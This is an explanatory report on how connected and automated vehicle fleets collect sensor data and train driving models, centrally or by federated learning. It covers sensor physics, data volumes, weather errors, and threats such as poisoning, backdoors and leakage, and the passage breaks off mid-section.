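# Sensor data in connected and automated vehicles and the security of training on it

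## How a fleet of vehicles trains a shared model

A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or servers and does some or all of the driving itself. It carries cameras, radar, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), a satellite positioning receiver and motion sensors. Its control units also report speed, steering and braking over an in-vehicle network, the CAN bus. Machine-learning models turn these readings into driving decisions, and engineers improve the models by training them on records from vehicles on the road. This training is a security risk because someone who gets false records into it may change how every vehicle that runs the resulting model behaves. The records also contain private information about drivers and passers-by.

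The models do different jobs. An object detector draws a labelled box around each car, pedestrian or sign in a camera image or lidar scan. A trajectory predictor estimates where surrounding vehicles will go next from their recent positions and speeds. A driver-monitoring model detects drowsiness or distraction from images of the cabin. An intrusion detector flags messages on the CAN bus that do not fit the normal traffic between control units and may come from an attacker.

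### Moving the data or moving the model

In central collection, vehicles send recordings to the manufacturer, whose engineers select and label them and train one model on the pooled set. The engineers can inspect any recording they doubt. Limited bandwidth and privacy law make this difficult. *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) puts the raw output of one vehicle at 20 to 40 terabytes a day, though *A Survey of Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023), a shorter survey by largely the same team, puts it at one to two terabytes. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cherukuri, Sha and Huang, 2025) cites about 4 megabits per second as what a fast 5G link may deliver to each vehicle. At that rate, one terabyte takes 23 days to upload, and 20 terabytes take more than a year.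 Privacy law applies because camera and location logs are personal data in many countries.

Federated learning keeps the recordings in the vehicles. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Each device, called a client, trains on its own data, and a server combines the results into a shared model. In a fleet, each client is a vehicle. Sending model parameters instead of recordings greatly reduces data traffic. YOLOv8x, one of the detectors that Cherukuri and colleagues tested, has 68 million parameters. At four bytes each, they take up roughly 270 megabytes, which the same 5G link could carry in nine minutes.

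Manufacturers want data from many vehicles because the events that matter most are rare. Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedWM-Guard*, note that odd construction layouts and near-misses are scattered across the fleet, while any one vehicle sees only a narrow range of driving situations. *Sense4FL* (2025) gives the example of several Cruise robotaxis that became tangled in overhead transit wires and caution tape they had failed to detect in extreme weather.

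### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds, and in its standard form each round has four steps.

1. The server sends the current model to the participating vehicles.
2. Each vehicle trains its copy on its own records, usually for several passes. It works out how the error on a small batch changes with each parameter and shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error.
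3. Each vehicle sends back its new parameters, or the difference from the copy it received (its update), together with the number of examples it trained on.
4. The server combines what it receives into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

The rule for step 4 is the aggregation rule. The usual choice, federated averaging, weights each vehicle by its number of examples:

θ_new = (n₁/n)·θ₁ + (n₂/n)·θ₂ + … + (n_K/n)·θ_K, where n = n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K

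Here K is the number of vehicles, θ₁ is the list of parameters that vehicle 1 sends back, and n₁ is the number of examples it trained on.

Suppose vehicles A, B and C hold 100, 100 and 200 examples. The total is 400, so their weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If a parameter starts the round at 1.0 and local training moves it to 1.2 in A, 0.8 in B and 1.6 in C, its new shared value is 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.3. An unweighted average would give 1.2. The server repeats this calculation for every parameter.

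The server never receives the examples, so it cannot count them and relies on vehicle C's report of 200. Had C reported 600, its weight would have risen to 3/4 and the shared value to 1.45, even with the same update from C. An attacker can also enlarge the update itself, which robust aggregation rules try to limit.

Weighting by number of examples has a mathematical justification. If every vehicle took one training step on all its records, the weighted average would equal one step of central training on the pooled 400 examples, because the gradient of an average error is the average of the gradients. In practice, vehicles take many steps between rounds to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with training that synchronises after every step. Taking many steps means the result no longer exactly matches central training, and the size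 of the gap depends on how much the vehicles' data differ.

Labelling is also harder than with central collection. Human annotators cannot draw boxes on images that never leave the car, so the labels have to come from the vehicle. For some tasks, ordinary driving produces them. A model that predicts the steering angle from the camera image can use the angle the driver chose, and a model that predicts another car's trajectory can use the path that car took over the next few seconds. Driving does not produce labels for object detection, so researchers combine a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one. In either case, a fault or manipulation inside the vehicle can corrupt the labels as well as the sensor data.

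### Vehicles that see different roads

Data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when their distribution differs from client to client. Cars in a fleet differ, for example, in how much snow they encounter and in whether they drive mostly on motorways or among delivery vans and cyclists. During local training, each copy of the model adapts to its own vehicle's roads, so the average of the copies may suit none of those roads well. A common remedy, FedProx, keeps the copies closer together by adding a penalty to the local objective that grows with the square of the distance from the shared model. Another is to let each vehicle keep a personalised version, which is the dominant approach in driver monitoring, where behaviour varies with personal habits and cultural background.

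Cherukuri and colleagues tested federated detectors on a simulated fleet, running the clients one after another on a single data-centre GPU. They divided three public driving datasets among four to eight clients and scored the detectors by mean average precision, a 0-to-100 measure of how well a detector finds and names objects. With YOLOv8, federated averaging reached 87.5 on KITTI, 61.5 on BDD100K and 60.6 on nuScenes, compared with 81.6, 61.4 and 56.3 for central training. The comparison favours the federated detectors, which trained for ten rounds of three passes over the data, while the central model trained for ten passes in total.

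Their split also varies the amount of data per client more than the kind, so it is less uneven than real roads would be. The largest BDD100K client held 356,110 labelled cars and the smallest 5,403, but the largest had about 13 pedestrians for every 100 cars and the smallest about 12. When the server merged updates as they arrived instead of waiting for every client, the YOLOv8 score fell to 45.7 on BDD100K and 41.8 on nuScenes. That drop is a concern for real fleets, where cars move in and out of coverage.

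Differences between vehicles also make it harder to filter out malicious updates. The only car in the fleet that drives on ice will send an unusual update, and so will a car under an attacker's control. A filter strict enough to reject the attacker's update may also reject the one from the car on ice, which the fleet most needs to learn from. Liu and Papadimitratos list this problem among the open questions for their own defence.

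### Training without a server

In decentralised federated learning, vehicles exchange models over direct radio links instead of through a server. Each vehicle trains its model locally, sends it to the vehicles within reach, and replaces it with a weighted average of its own model and theirs. Chellapandi and colleagues write the weights as a table, the mixing matrix, in which the entry for vehicles i and j is zero if the two do not communicate. The table is symmetric and every row and column adds up to one, so an exchange mixes the vehicles' values without changing their overall average.

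For example, four vehicles could form a ring, with each averaging its model with those of its two neighbours and giving each of the three models weight 1/3. If one parameter starts at 9 in the first vehicle and 0 in the other three, its values are 3, 3, 0 and 3 after one exchange and 3, 2, 2 and 2 after a second. Every vehicle is then near the true average of 2.25, although the first and third never exchanged models directly. A manipulated model would spread the same way, affecting the neighbours after one exchange and the far side of the ring after two.

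Decentralised training has no server, so there is no single point of failure and no operator to trust. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (2025) attributes its growing use in vehicle research to distrust of the central aggregator. However, training converges more slowly when data differ between vehicles, and each vehicle's neighbours change as the cars move. Only two of the 25 federated vehicle studies that Chellapandi and colleagues tabulate are decentralised.

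### Poisoning, leakage and honest error

Poisoning attacks a model's integrity, meaning whether it does what its makers intended. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training examples or their labels, and the model learns from them. In model poisoning, the attacker sends a manipulated update regardless of what the local records contain. Model poisoning therefore requires federated learning or something like it, while data poisoning also works when data is collected centrally.

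Ordinary testing can reveal poisoning that just makes the model worse. A backdoor is harder to find. The model learns a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present, and it performs as well as before on ordinary test data. Liu and Papadimitratos describe a backdoor attack on world models, which predict how a traffic scene will develop under each action the car might take. Their attacker controls vehicles with valid credentials and sends updates that leave short-range predictions intact. When the trigger is present, an obstacle vanishes or shifts several steps into the predicted future, where the planner chooses its path. They have described the threat and a plan for testing it but have not published results, so it is unknown how well such an attack works.

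Clean-label poisoning alters the inputs but leaves every label correct, so an annotator who checks a poisoned picture of a truck sees the right label and passes it. Researchers usually report the poisoning rate of such attacks, which is the share of training examples the attacker corrupted, and the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the intended error occurs. Definitions of the attack success rate vary from study to study.

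Leakage attacks target confidentiality. Recordings in a central store can expose drivers and bystanders directly. Federated learning removes that store but not the whole risk, because model updates are computed from the recordings. In gradient inversion, for instance, an attacker reconstructs training examples from those updates.

False records also arise without an attacker. Snow, heavy rain and fog degrade what the sensors capture, a knocked camera points slightly the wrong way, and automatic labelling makes mistakes. In federated learning, the server receives the effects of these faults in the same form as those of a deliberate attack. Unlike a fault, an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it.

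### Where an attacker can stand

What an attacker can do depends on the point of access. The table sets out five positions, which one person may combine.

| Position | What the attacker can alter | What the attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| At the roadside | The scene, or the signals that reach passing sensors | Messages that vehicles broadcast |
| Owning one vehicle | That vehicle's records and labels; in federated learning also its update and its reported number of examples | Each version of the shared model that the vehicle receives |
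| Controlling many vehicles | The same for all of them, in coordination | The same, across the whole group |
| Supplying data or labels | Recordings or annotations that a manufacturer buys for central training, or public data that it uses to prepare a model | The material the supplier handles |
| Running the server | The choice of participants, the averaging and the model sent back | Each vehicle's update, unless cryptography hides it; in central collection, the recordings themselves |

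A roadside attacker needs no credentials and doesn't have to break into any system, because the victim's own sensors record the false data that enters training. Digital signatures give limited protection against attackers inside the fleet because, as Liu and Papadimitratos note, a signature establishes where an update came from but not whether the sender means well. A group of vehicles can also split one harmful change into pieces that each look ordinary.

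### What carmakers do in practice

Carmakers' announcements from 2025 and 2026 describe collecting data centrally, usually as short recordings around particular events. Mercedes-Benz trained only on data from test vehicles until the end of July 2025, when it began to include customers' cars, according to Automotive World's *More safety on the roads*. The cars store video temporarily, for example during hard braking, and send selected clips to the company. Volkswagen Group's *Learning from data* lists similar triggers, including emergency braking and sudden evasive manoeuvres. The group planned to collect data in around 40 European countries from January 2026, according to Škoda's *Volkswagen Group launches initiative for greater road safety* (2026). BMW began in Germany on 1 April 2026, according to BMW Group's *Start der Erhebung von Bilddaten aus BMW Kundenfahrzeugen* (2026). BMWBlog reports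 that the programme now covers other EU countries, with up to 120 seconds of video per event. In August 2026 Hyundai announced plans to collect data continuously from its global fleet, starting with one sedan in South Korea, according to WardsAuto.

In its *Data Provision Disclosure*, Tesla uses "Fleet Learning" to mean collecting video clips of several megabytes that owners agree to share, rather than federated training. Tesla could potentially collect data from a very large fleet, as Electrek describes millions of vehicles gathering driving scenarios.

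These programmes ask for the owner's consent. Their privacy measures can weaken security. BMW deletes the vehicle identification number as soon as a recording reaches its servers, so that nobody can link the data to a particular car. This would also make it hard to trace a series of suspicious clips to one vehicle.

The car industry uses federated learning in production, but between data centres. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a system with two clients and a server in Japan, built because several countries restrict the export of driving data. The system had been in production for over a year, had about 30 data scientists as users and had released a dozen models, most of them as good as locally trained ones or better. The model passes from one client to the other in turn, which avoids the dilution that federated averaging causes when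 it combines each participant's contribution with the others in the round in which it arrives.

Work with actual vehicles is smaller. Volvo Cars and Zenseact, a developer of driving software, joined the research centre AI Sweden in a project of about 5.5 million Swedish kronor that uses a development fleet to find out what future cars would need to train on board. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning* describes sending data to a central training hub as today's normal practice. The funding agency Vinnova's entry, also titled *Federated Fleet Learning*, still listed the project as ongoing in March 2026 and reported no results. Volvo's truck business finished a separate project in August 2025 that put data-collection systems on test and customer vehicles. Vinnova's *FREEPORT* mentions a demonstration of road-slipperiness monitoring with ten on-board devices, which processed data on the device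 but stopped short of training a shared model across a fleet. AECC's *Distributed Battery Electric Vehicle (BEV) Range Estimation via Personalized Federated Learning* presents a proof of concept from Toyota and the software company FEDML for estimating the range of electric cars.

None of these accounts shows customers' cars jointly training a driving model in production, and public evidence that any carmaker does this is thin. Solooki, an engineer at a company that sells federated-learning systems, writes in *From Pilot to Production* that most federated-learning projects in transport remain pilots. Hardware is part of the reason. In simulations by Cherukuri and colleagues, training at the highest image resolution took 50 to 67 gigabytes of GPU memory with batches of 32 images, and 8 to 11 gigabytes with batches of four. In a car, the same processor would also have to run the driving software.

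Research on federated fleets relies on simulation and public datasets. Nearly all the federated intrusion detectors in *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) combine plain federated averaging with published CAN recordings. *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (Borazjani, Nadimi and colleagues, 2026) describes federated training in vehicles as largely unexplored for large models that take in several kinds of sensor data and serve several tasks at once, and its case study uses Waymo's public dataset. Data poisoning is already a risk in the central programmes that accept recordings from customers' cars, while model poisoning across a customer fleet is so far a threat to systems that manufacturers are still designing.

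## What the sensors record

Each of a vehicle's sensors measures something different, and each sometimes makes errors even when no one is attacking it. Anyone looking for falsified records in the training data has to distinguish them from these ordinary errors.

### Cameras

A camera sensor measures how much light falls on each cell of a grid during a short exposure. Colour filters let each cell record red, green or blue, and software fills in the two missing colours, so a finished image holds three numbers per pixel, usually between 0 and 255. The image does not record distance. A small car nearby and a lorry far away can cover the same pixels, so a model has to infer depth from perspective, familiar sizes or a second camera.

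*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) describes driving recordings from Switzerland whose main camera takes 30 colour images a second, each 1920 × 1080 pixels. At one byte per colour value, the uncompressed stream is 1920 × 1080 × 3 × 30 bytes, or about 187 megabytes a second (MB/s). Other set-ups record far less. *Quantitative Analysis of Storage Requirement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from a research car whose seven cameras each produced 11.5 MB/s, taking five slightly larger images a second and storing one byte per pixel.

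Road-facing images train models that detect objects, recognise traffic signs, assign every pixel to a class such as road or pavement, and predict the steering angle. The driver's own steering provides the labels for steering prediction. For the other tasks, people or automatic software must label the images, and more detailed labels take more work. In MUSES, annotators assigned each pixel of 2,500 images to one of 19 classes and separated individual cars and people, which took 4.6 hours per image on average. They first labelled each image on its own, then corrected the labels using lidar data, neighbouring frames and a clear-weather recording of the same place. This let them label cars hidden by darkness or a raindrop.

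Night, fog, rain, snow and low sun all degrade camera images. For *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) ran cameras, lidars and radars outdoors for two years, aimed at fixed targets up to 250 metres away, and published case studies of individual days. On a wet day in October 2022, heavy rain reduced the fine detail the camera resolved on a test pattern. A few hours later, a much lighter shower at times reduced it further because drops had settled on the window of the camera housing, so a weather report for that hour would not have predicted the worse images.

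The driver-monitoring camera sits inside the cabin and often uses infrared so that it works at night. A monochrome sensor with 1280 by 800 pixels at 30 frames a second would produce about 31 MB/s. In public datasets such as State Farm Distracted Driver Detection, drivers act out listed activities, and each image is labeled with the activity the driver was told to perform. Acted distraction may differ from real distraction. Sunglasses, strong side light and a hand in front of the face all hide facial features the model needs. The images are some of the most sensitive data in the car because they show identifiable people.

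### Lidar

A lidar sends out short pulses of infrared laser light and times their echoes. *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* gives the range as R = c·τ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the time between pulse and echo. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo from 60 metres away returns after 400 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured range by 15 centimetres.

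The sensor computes each point's x, y and z coordinates from the range and the direction of the beam, and records the strength of the reflection with them. It delivers a new point cloud ten or twenty times a second. At 1.3 million points a second and 16 bytes per point (four numbers of four bytes), the stream is about 21 MB/s. Wang and colleagues' largest lidar produced 2.3 million points a second. Each point took 26 bytes because the software also stored a timestamp and the number of the laser that fired, and the measured rate was 60 MB/s.

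*A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) describes point clouds as sparse, noisy and unordered. The points have no grid and can be shuffled without changing the scene, unlike the pixels of an image. PointNet, an early neural network for such data, therefore processes each point in the same way and combines the results with a function that ignores their order. Sparsity is the larger practical problem. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so only three or four in each row hit a road sign 60 centimetres wide.

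Developers use lidar data to train models that find objects in three dimensions, segment the scene and locate the car on a detailed map. For object detection, annotators draw a 3D box around the points that belong to each car or pedestrian, often with the camera image alongside for reference. Distant objects may have too few points for this. Brödermann and colleagues labelled camera images instead, because bad weather had left their point clouds too sparse to annotate reliably.

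The sensor registers only light that returns to it, so glass, very dark surfaces and objects beyond its range leave gaps in the point cloud. Kim and Kaur point out that the system then treats these gaps as empty space. Mirror-like surfaces produce points where there is no object.

### Lidar in fog, rain and snow

Both surveys by Chellapandi and colleagues state that lidar, unlike cameras, detects objects accurately even in adverse weather, but they cite no measurement for this. The claim is right about darkness, because lidar emits its own light, but measurements in fog and rain contradict it.

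For *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle’s LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, Kim, Park and Kim (2023) drove a test car past 60-centimetre square boards on a Korean proving ground that can produce rain of 10 to 40 millimetres an hour and fog with a visibility of 50 to 150 metres. They repeated each combination of weather and distance five times. Light rain reduced lidar detection the least and thick fog the most. Retroreflective film, which covers road signs and sends light straight back to its source, kept at least 74% of its lidar points even in heavy rain and thick fog. Under the same conditions, aluminium and steel boards disappeared from the data at 20 to 30 metres.

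Pedestrians are harder for lidar to detect than road signs because they lack the signs' reflective film. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions (2021)* describes a weather-chamber test in which the lidar detected a person from 47 metres in thinner fog. In dense fog, it detected a person only from 13 metres, with too few points to recognise anyone. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 13 metres in less than a second.

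Even haze that most drivers would hardly call fog can impair lidar. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* (Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of three lidars kept outdoors in Germany for six months, facing painted boards 50 to 66 metres away. For all three, the chance of detecting a board fell sharply once visibility dropped to around 2,000 metres. A roof kept most water off the sensors, so the result understates the effect on a car on a wet road.

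Weather also adds points to lidar data. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather (2023)* reports that a lidar in fog detects the droplets as a ring of points close around the sensor, and that rain affects lidar much more than radar. According to *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds (2022)*, the spray behind a fast vehicle and exhaust in cold air can both look like objects. As the temperature falls, fewer points land on the car ahead and more on the exhaust cloud behind it.

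The number of false points depends on the lidar product. In Linnhoff and colleagues' fog recordings, one lidar began to register droplets when visibility fell below 2,500 metres and another below 800 metres, while a third registered almost none. In rain of 59 millimetres an hour, the first produced a false point for more than one beam in five, while the third peaked at a median of about one or two in a thousand. Two cars with different lidars could therefore drive through the same storm and contribute quite different errors to a shared model.

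The evidence on snow is more limited. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions (2021)* summarises a study which found that snowflakes more than ten metres from the sensor have little effect, and that false echoes again vary with the lidar model. Kim and colleagues cite another study that found a 25% loss of range in fog and snowfall but did not measure exactly how heavy either was.

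Smith and colleagues found in the field that the reflection from a target weakened in heavy rain while the number of points on it rose, which they attribute to extra scattering from its wet surface. A quality filter that rejects only sparse point clouds would accept such a record.

### Radar

Radar sends out radio waves, at around 77 gigahertz in current cars, and needs no daylight. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on vehicle perception, explain the usual method. The transmitter sweeps its frequency upwards in a short chirp, and the receiver mixes the echo with the signal that is going out at that moment. Because the echo left earlier, it has a lower frequency, and the difference grows with distance:

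f = S · 2R/c

Here S is how fast the frequency rises and R is the range. If the chirp climbs by 20 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from 60 metres away arrives 0.4 microseconds late and differs from the outgoing signal by 8 megahertz. Speed comes from the Doppler effect, which shifts the frequency of an echo from a moving object. The receiver measures this shift as a small change from one chirp to the next. Radar directly measures how fast something is approaching, while a camera can only estimate it from several frames.

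The volume of radar data depends on how early in the processing it is recorded. The rotating radar in MUSES stores the received power at about 7,500 distance steps in each of 400 directions, four times a second, or about 12 MB/s at one byte per value. Most car radars pass on only the strongest reflections, as a short list of points with position, speed and strength. Siemens' *The Data Deluge* repeats a 2017 industry estimate that one radar produces no more than 15 megabits a second, which is under 2 MB/s.

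Adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking rely on radar, which also provides input to object detectors and trackers. Few people can recognise a cyclist in a radar map, so annotators usually draw boxes around objects in the lidar or camera data and transfer the boxes to the radar data. A misplaced lidar box also produces a wrong radar label.

Radar measures angle poorly. A resolution of 0.9 degrees, as in MUSES, amounts to 1.6 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so two pedestrians side by side may appear as one. Guard rails and tunnel walls also reflect the waves a second time, so the radar records objects that do not exist. Weather affects radar too, though less than it affects lidar. Smith and colleagues found that the echo from one reflector weakened by about 0.16 decibels for every millimetre of rain per hour, which would leave roughly a quarter of the power at 40 millimetres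 an hour. After a morning of fog, the echo from another reflector stayed weak when the air had cleared, probably because water remained on the surfaces.

### Satellite positioning and inertial sensors

A GNSS receiver measures when signals from satellites arrive. Each signal carries the time at which it left and the satellite's orbit, so the delay gives a distance. The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, and an error of one microsecond lengthens every distance by 300 metres. For each satellite, the receiver therefore solves

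measured distance = true distance + c·b

where b is the clock error. Three coordinates and b make four unknowns, which is why a position requires at least four satellites.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation many times a second. Software adds up these readings to track the car's movement, so small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position estimate half a metre off after ten seconds and 18 metres off after a minute. A Kalman filter combines the inertial and GNSS readings, weighting each according to its expected error. GNSS stops the drift, while the inertial sensors track the car through tunnels and smooth out jumps in the GNSS position. With correction signals from a ground station, the positioning unit in MUSES is accurate to less than 10 centimetres and reports 30 times a second.

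Position records are small. Wang and colleagues measured just under 20 kilobytes a second (kB/s) from a receiver that reports 50 times a second. Developers use these records to train trajectory predictors and to help place lidar and camera data on a map. Trajectory prediction takes its inputs and labels from the same recording, so if the receiver places a whole drive two metres too far to the left, both shift together and comparing them will not reveal the error.

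Tall buildings cause the most common failure in satellite positioning by blocking some satellites and reflecting the signals of others. Reflected signals travel farther, so the satellites seem farther away than they are. The receiver may then report a position in the next street with high reported confidence. Spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false signals, can produce a similar record.

### The CAN bus

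A control unit on the CAN bus broadcasts short messages, each with an identifier and up to eight bytes of data, and all the other units can read them. When two units start to send at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first. The classic format has no field for the sender's address and no signature, so a receiver accepts a message with the right identifier no matter which unit sent it.

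Simple sensors take the physical measurements. For example, a toothed ring and a magnetic pickup count the turns of a wheel, and a control unit converts the count into a speed. A CAN bus that runs at 500 kilobits a second can carry at most 62.5 kB/s, including identifiers and checksums. Wang and colleagues report 218 kB/s, more than even the fastest classic CAN bus could carry. This is probably due to their log format. Their car recorded about 1,570 messages a second, so each took up about 138 bytes on disk, although a CAN message holds at most eight bytes of data.

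Intrusion detectors train on the raw messages. Other models use decoded values such as speed, acceleration and brake pressure, typically sampled every 200 milliseconds or every second, according to the shorter survey by Chellapandi and colleagues. In one federated study from their longer survey, a model predicts when a driver will use the turn signal. For intrusion detection, researchers insert attack messages into normal traffic and label them as they do so. The bus also supplies labels for other modalities, most obviously the steering angle for a camera image. If the log lags the camera by 200 milliseconds in a car travelling at 25 metres a second, each image is paired with the steering angle from five metres further back on the road.

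A worn tyre that has lost 2% of its circumference turns more often per kilometre, so the car records a speed 2% too high. Carmakers create a larger obstacle to shared training by assigning identifiers as they please and seldom publishing the list. The same number can stand for door locks in one model and wheel speed in another.

### Messages from other vehicles

A vehicle sends its position, speed, heading and braking in basic safety messages, usually ten times a second. The receiving car stores what the sending car's GNSS receiver and control units produced, including their errors. At that rate, 100 vehicles within range sending 300-byte messages would produce 300 kB/s, several times what a CAN bus carries.

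Developers use the messages to train trajectory predictors, collision warnings and detectors for implausible reports. Later messages show where the sender went, which provides labels for prediction. Labels for false reports come almost entirely from simulation, because in real traffic nobody knows the true position of every sender. Crowded radio channels lose messages, and the rest arrive late. A car travelling at 30 metres a second has moved three metres by the time its message is 100 milliseconds old. Vehicles and pedestrians without a transmitter are missing from the record.

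### How much data a vehicle produces

The shorter survey by Chellapandi and colleagues puts a car's daily output at one to two terabytes, citing a review of business models for car data. The longer one puts it at 20 to 40 terabytes, citing a web article. Neither survey states how long the car drives or whether it compresses the data. The rates below are illustrative figures for single devices, and the upload times assume a 5G link at 4 megabits a second.

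| Source | Assumption | Rate | One hour of driving | Time to upload that hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 1920 × 1080 pixels, 3 bytes each, 30 frames a second, uncompressed | 187 MB/s | 672 GB | 15.5 days |
| Lidar | 1.3 million points a second, 16 bytes each | 21 MB/s | 75 GB | 42 hours |
| CAN bus | 500 kilobits a second, fully loaded | 62.5 kB/s | 225 MB | 7.5 minutes |

Eight such cameras and one lidar produce about 1.5 gigabytes a second, or 5.5 terabytes an hour. A robotaxi with this equipment records 20 to 40 terabytes in four to seven hours of driving. A privately owned car with the same equipment, recording only ten frames a second, produces 1.9 terabytes in an hour of driving. Each survey's figure can therefore be correct for some vehicles.

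The amount of data a car records in a day depends heavily on how long it is driven. Wang and colleagues' car produced 167 MB/s, which they convert to 14.4 terabytes a day by assuming that it never stops. Americans drive for 60 minutes on an average day, according to a survey they cite, and in that time the same car would record 0.6 terabytes. Video compression would reduce the volume much further, usually with some loss of fine detail.

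No car can store this much sensor data for long. In central collection, the rule that selects clips for upload therefore determines which faults and manipulations can reach the training set. In federated learning, each vehicle trains on whatever it still has in storage. As new records replace old ones, the shared model can lose what it learned from the old ones, a problem Chellapandi and colleagues list as catastrophic forgetting.

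### Combining the sensors

No single sensor measures colour, distance and speed equally well, so many vehicles combine several. Sensor fusion methods differ in the stage at which they combine the data.

Early fusion combines the measurements before a model interprets them. For example, software can project each lidar point onto the camera image and attach the colour of the pixel where it lands. The model can then learn from fine correspondences between the lidar and camera data, but this approach needs more computing power and very precise alignment.

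In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a final step compares the results. Khan and colleagues describe a common method that projects the lidar's 3D box onto the image and accepts a match with the camera's box if the two overlap enough. Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area the boxes cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, offset horizontally by 20 pixels, share 8,000 of 12,000 pixels, a score of 0.67. At an offset of 50 pixels the score is 0.33, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would count two objects. Engineers can replace one detector without retraining the other, but the final step has no access to the raw data behind each box.

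Intermediate fusion lies between the two. Each sensor has its own network, which turns the sensor's data into a map of learned features, often laid out as a view of the road from above. Further layers combine the maps into a single prediction. The training data shape both what the model recognises and how much weight it gives each sensor in each situation. Some cars in a mixed fleet lack a lidar or radar and can train only parts of such a model.

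### Calibration and time alignment

Fusion requires software to know where each sensor sits and when it took its reading. Calibration supplies the position and angle of every sensor on the car, along with the optical properties of the camera. With these, software computes where a lidar point appears in the image. In its simplest form,

u = f·X/Z + u₀

where u is the pixel column, X the point's distance to the side, Z its distance ahead, f the focal length in pixels and u₀ the centre of the image. The MUSES camera's field of view gives f of about 1,200. At 50 metres, a pedestrian half a metre wide covers 12 columns. If a knock turns the camera by half a degree, every point lands about ten columns off, so most of the pedestrian's lidar points fall on the background beside them. Vibration and heat can cause such shifts without any impact, as *Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection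 Under Sensor Degradation* notes.

Timing is harder because the sensors record at different rates. In MUSES the camera takes 30 images a second, the lidar ten scans and the radar four. Even if software pairs each camera image with the nearest radar scan, the two can be 125 milliseconds apart, and a car at 25 metres a second covers about three metres in that time. The car also moves 2.5 metres during a single lidar scan, which distorts the scan. Software can use GNSS and inertial data to correct for the car's own motion, but these data don't include the motion of other road users, so an oncoming lorry stays smeared or displaced.

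When sensor data is poorly aligned, each sensor's output can still look correct on its own, but a model trained on the record learns false correspondences between the sensors. If the lidar boxes serve as labels for the images, those labels are also wrong.

### Public datasets

Most research on these models uses the same few datasets. KITTI, one of the oldest, has stereo camera images, lidar, and GNSS and inertial data, but no bad weather. nuScenes adds radar and has six cameras covering all directions around the car. The Waymo Open Dataset provides images and dense point clouds from several lidars, including some night scenes. Later extensions include labels for individual pixels as well as bounding boxes.

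Few driving datasets include measurements of how severe the weather was. Linnhoff and colleagues note that nuScenes describes the weather in words. Smith and colleagues warn that developers cannot tell from a label such as "heavy" rain whether a model has been exposed to the heaviest rain it will encounter. They measured the weather closely at their own test site, but the site had very little snow and its sensors were stationary.

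The standard collection of safety messages is VeReMi, a simulation in which some vehicles broadcast false positions and researchers know which ones. The Car-Hacking dataset from Korea University and ROAD from Oak Ridge National Laboratory cover the CAN bus, and each contains normal traffic and labelled attacks. These CAN datasets come from a handful of cars, and a detector that scores well on one of them has learned the message timing of a particular car model.

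The table summarises the modalities; its rates are illustrations for one device or channel.

| Modality | Form | Rate | Label source | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road-facing camera | Grid of pixels with three colour values | 187 MB/s uncompressed at 30 frames a second | People or labelling software; the driver's steering for steering models | Darkness, glare, fog, drops on the window |
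| In-cabin camera | Images of the driver, often infrared | 31 MB/s uncompressed | Acted activities or human annotation | Sunglasses, side light, a covered face |
| Lidar | Unordered 3D points with reflection strength | 21 MB/s | 3D boxes that people or software draw | Missing points in fog and heavy rain; false points from droplets, spray and exhaust |
| Radar | Power map, or a list of points with speed | Under 2 MB/s as points, about 12 MB/s as a map | Boxes from lidar or camera | Coarse angles, repeated reflections |
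| GNSS with inertial sensors | Time series of position, speed and orientation | About 20 kB/s | The vehicle's own later path | Reflections between buildings, drift in tunnels |
| CAN bus | Messages with an identifier and up to eight bytes | At most 62.5 kB/s at 500 kilobits a second | Inserted attacks; later driver actions | Wrong scaling, delay, identifiers that differ between models |
| Safety messages | Broadcast position, speed and heading | 300 kB/s from 100 vehicles | Simulation; the sender's later path | The sender's own sensor errors, lost or late messages |

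## How false readings enter the training record

A false sensor reading affects a model only once it becomes part of a training example, after passing through several devices and sometimes several companies. For example, a customer's car may be driving through a town at 50 kilometres an hour when a cyclist comes out from between two parked vans. The driver brakes hard, and the front camera takes a picture at that moment. The picture may later help train a detector to recognise cyclists or a planning model to decide when to brake.

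### From the sensor to the training set

The lidar, radar, GNSS receiver and control units supply readings alongside the camera's images. Someone at the roadside can cause false readings by changing the scene or transmitting a false signal, and the car's owner can do so by tampering with a sensor or replacing it. Low sun or a raindrop on the windscreen can also cause them, for example by hiding a cyclist from the camera.

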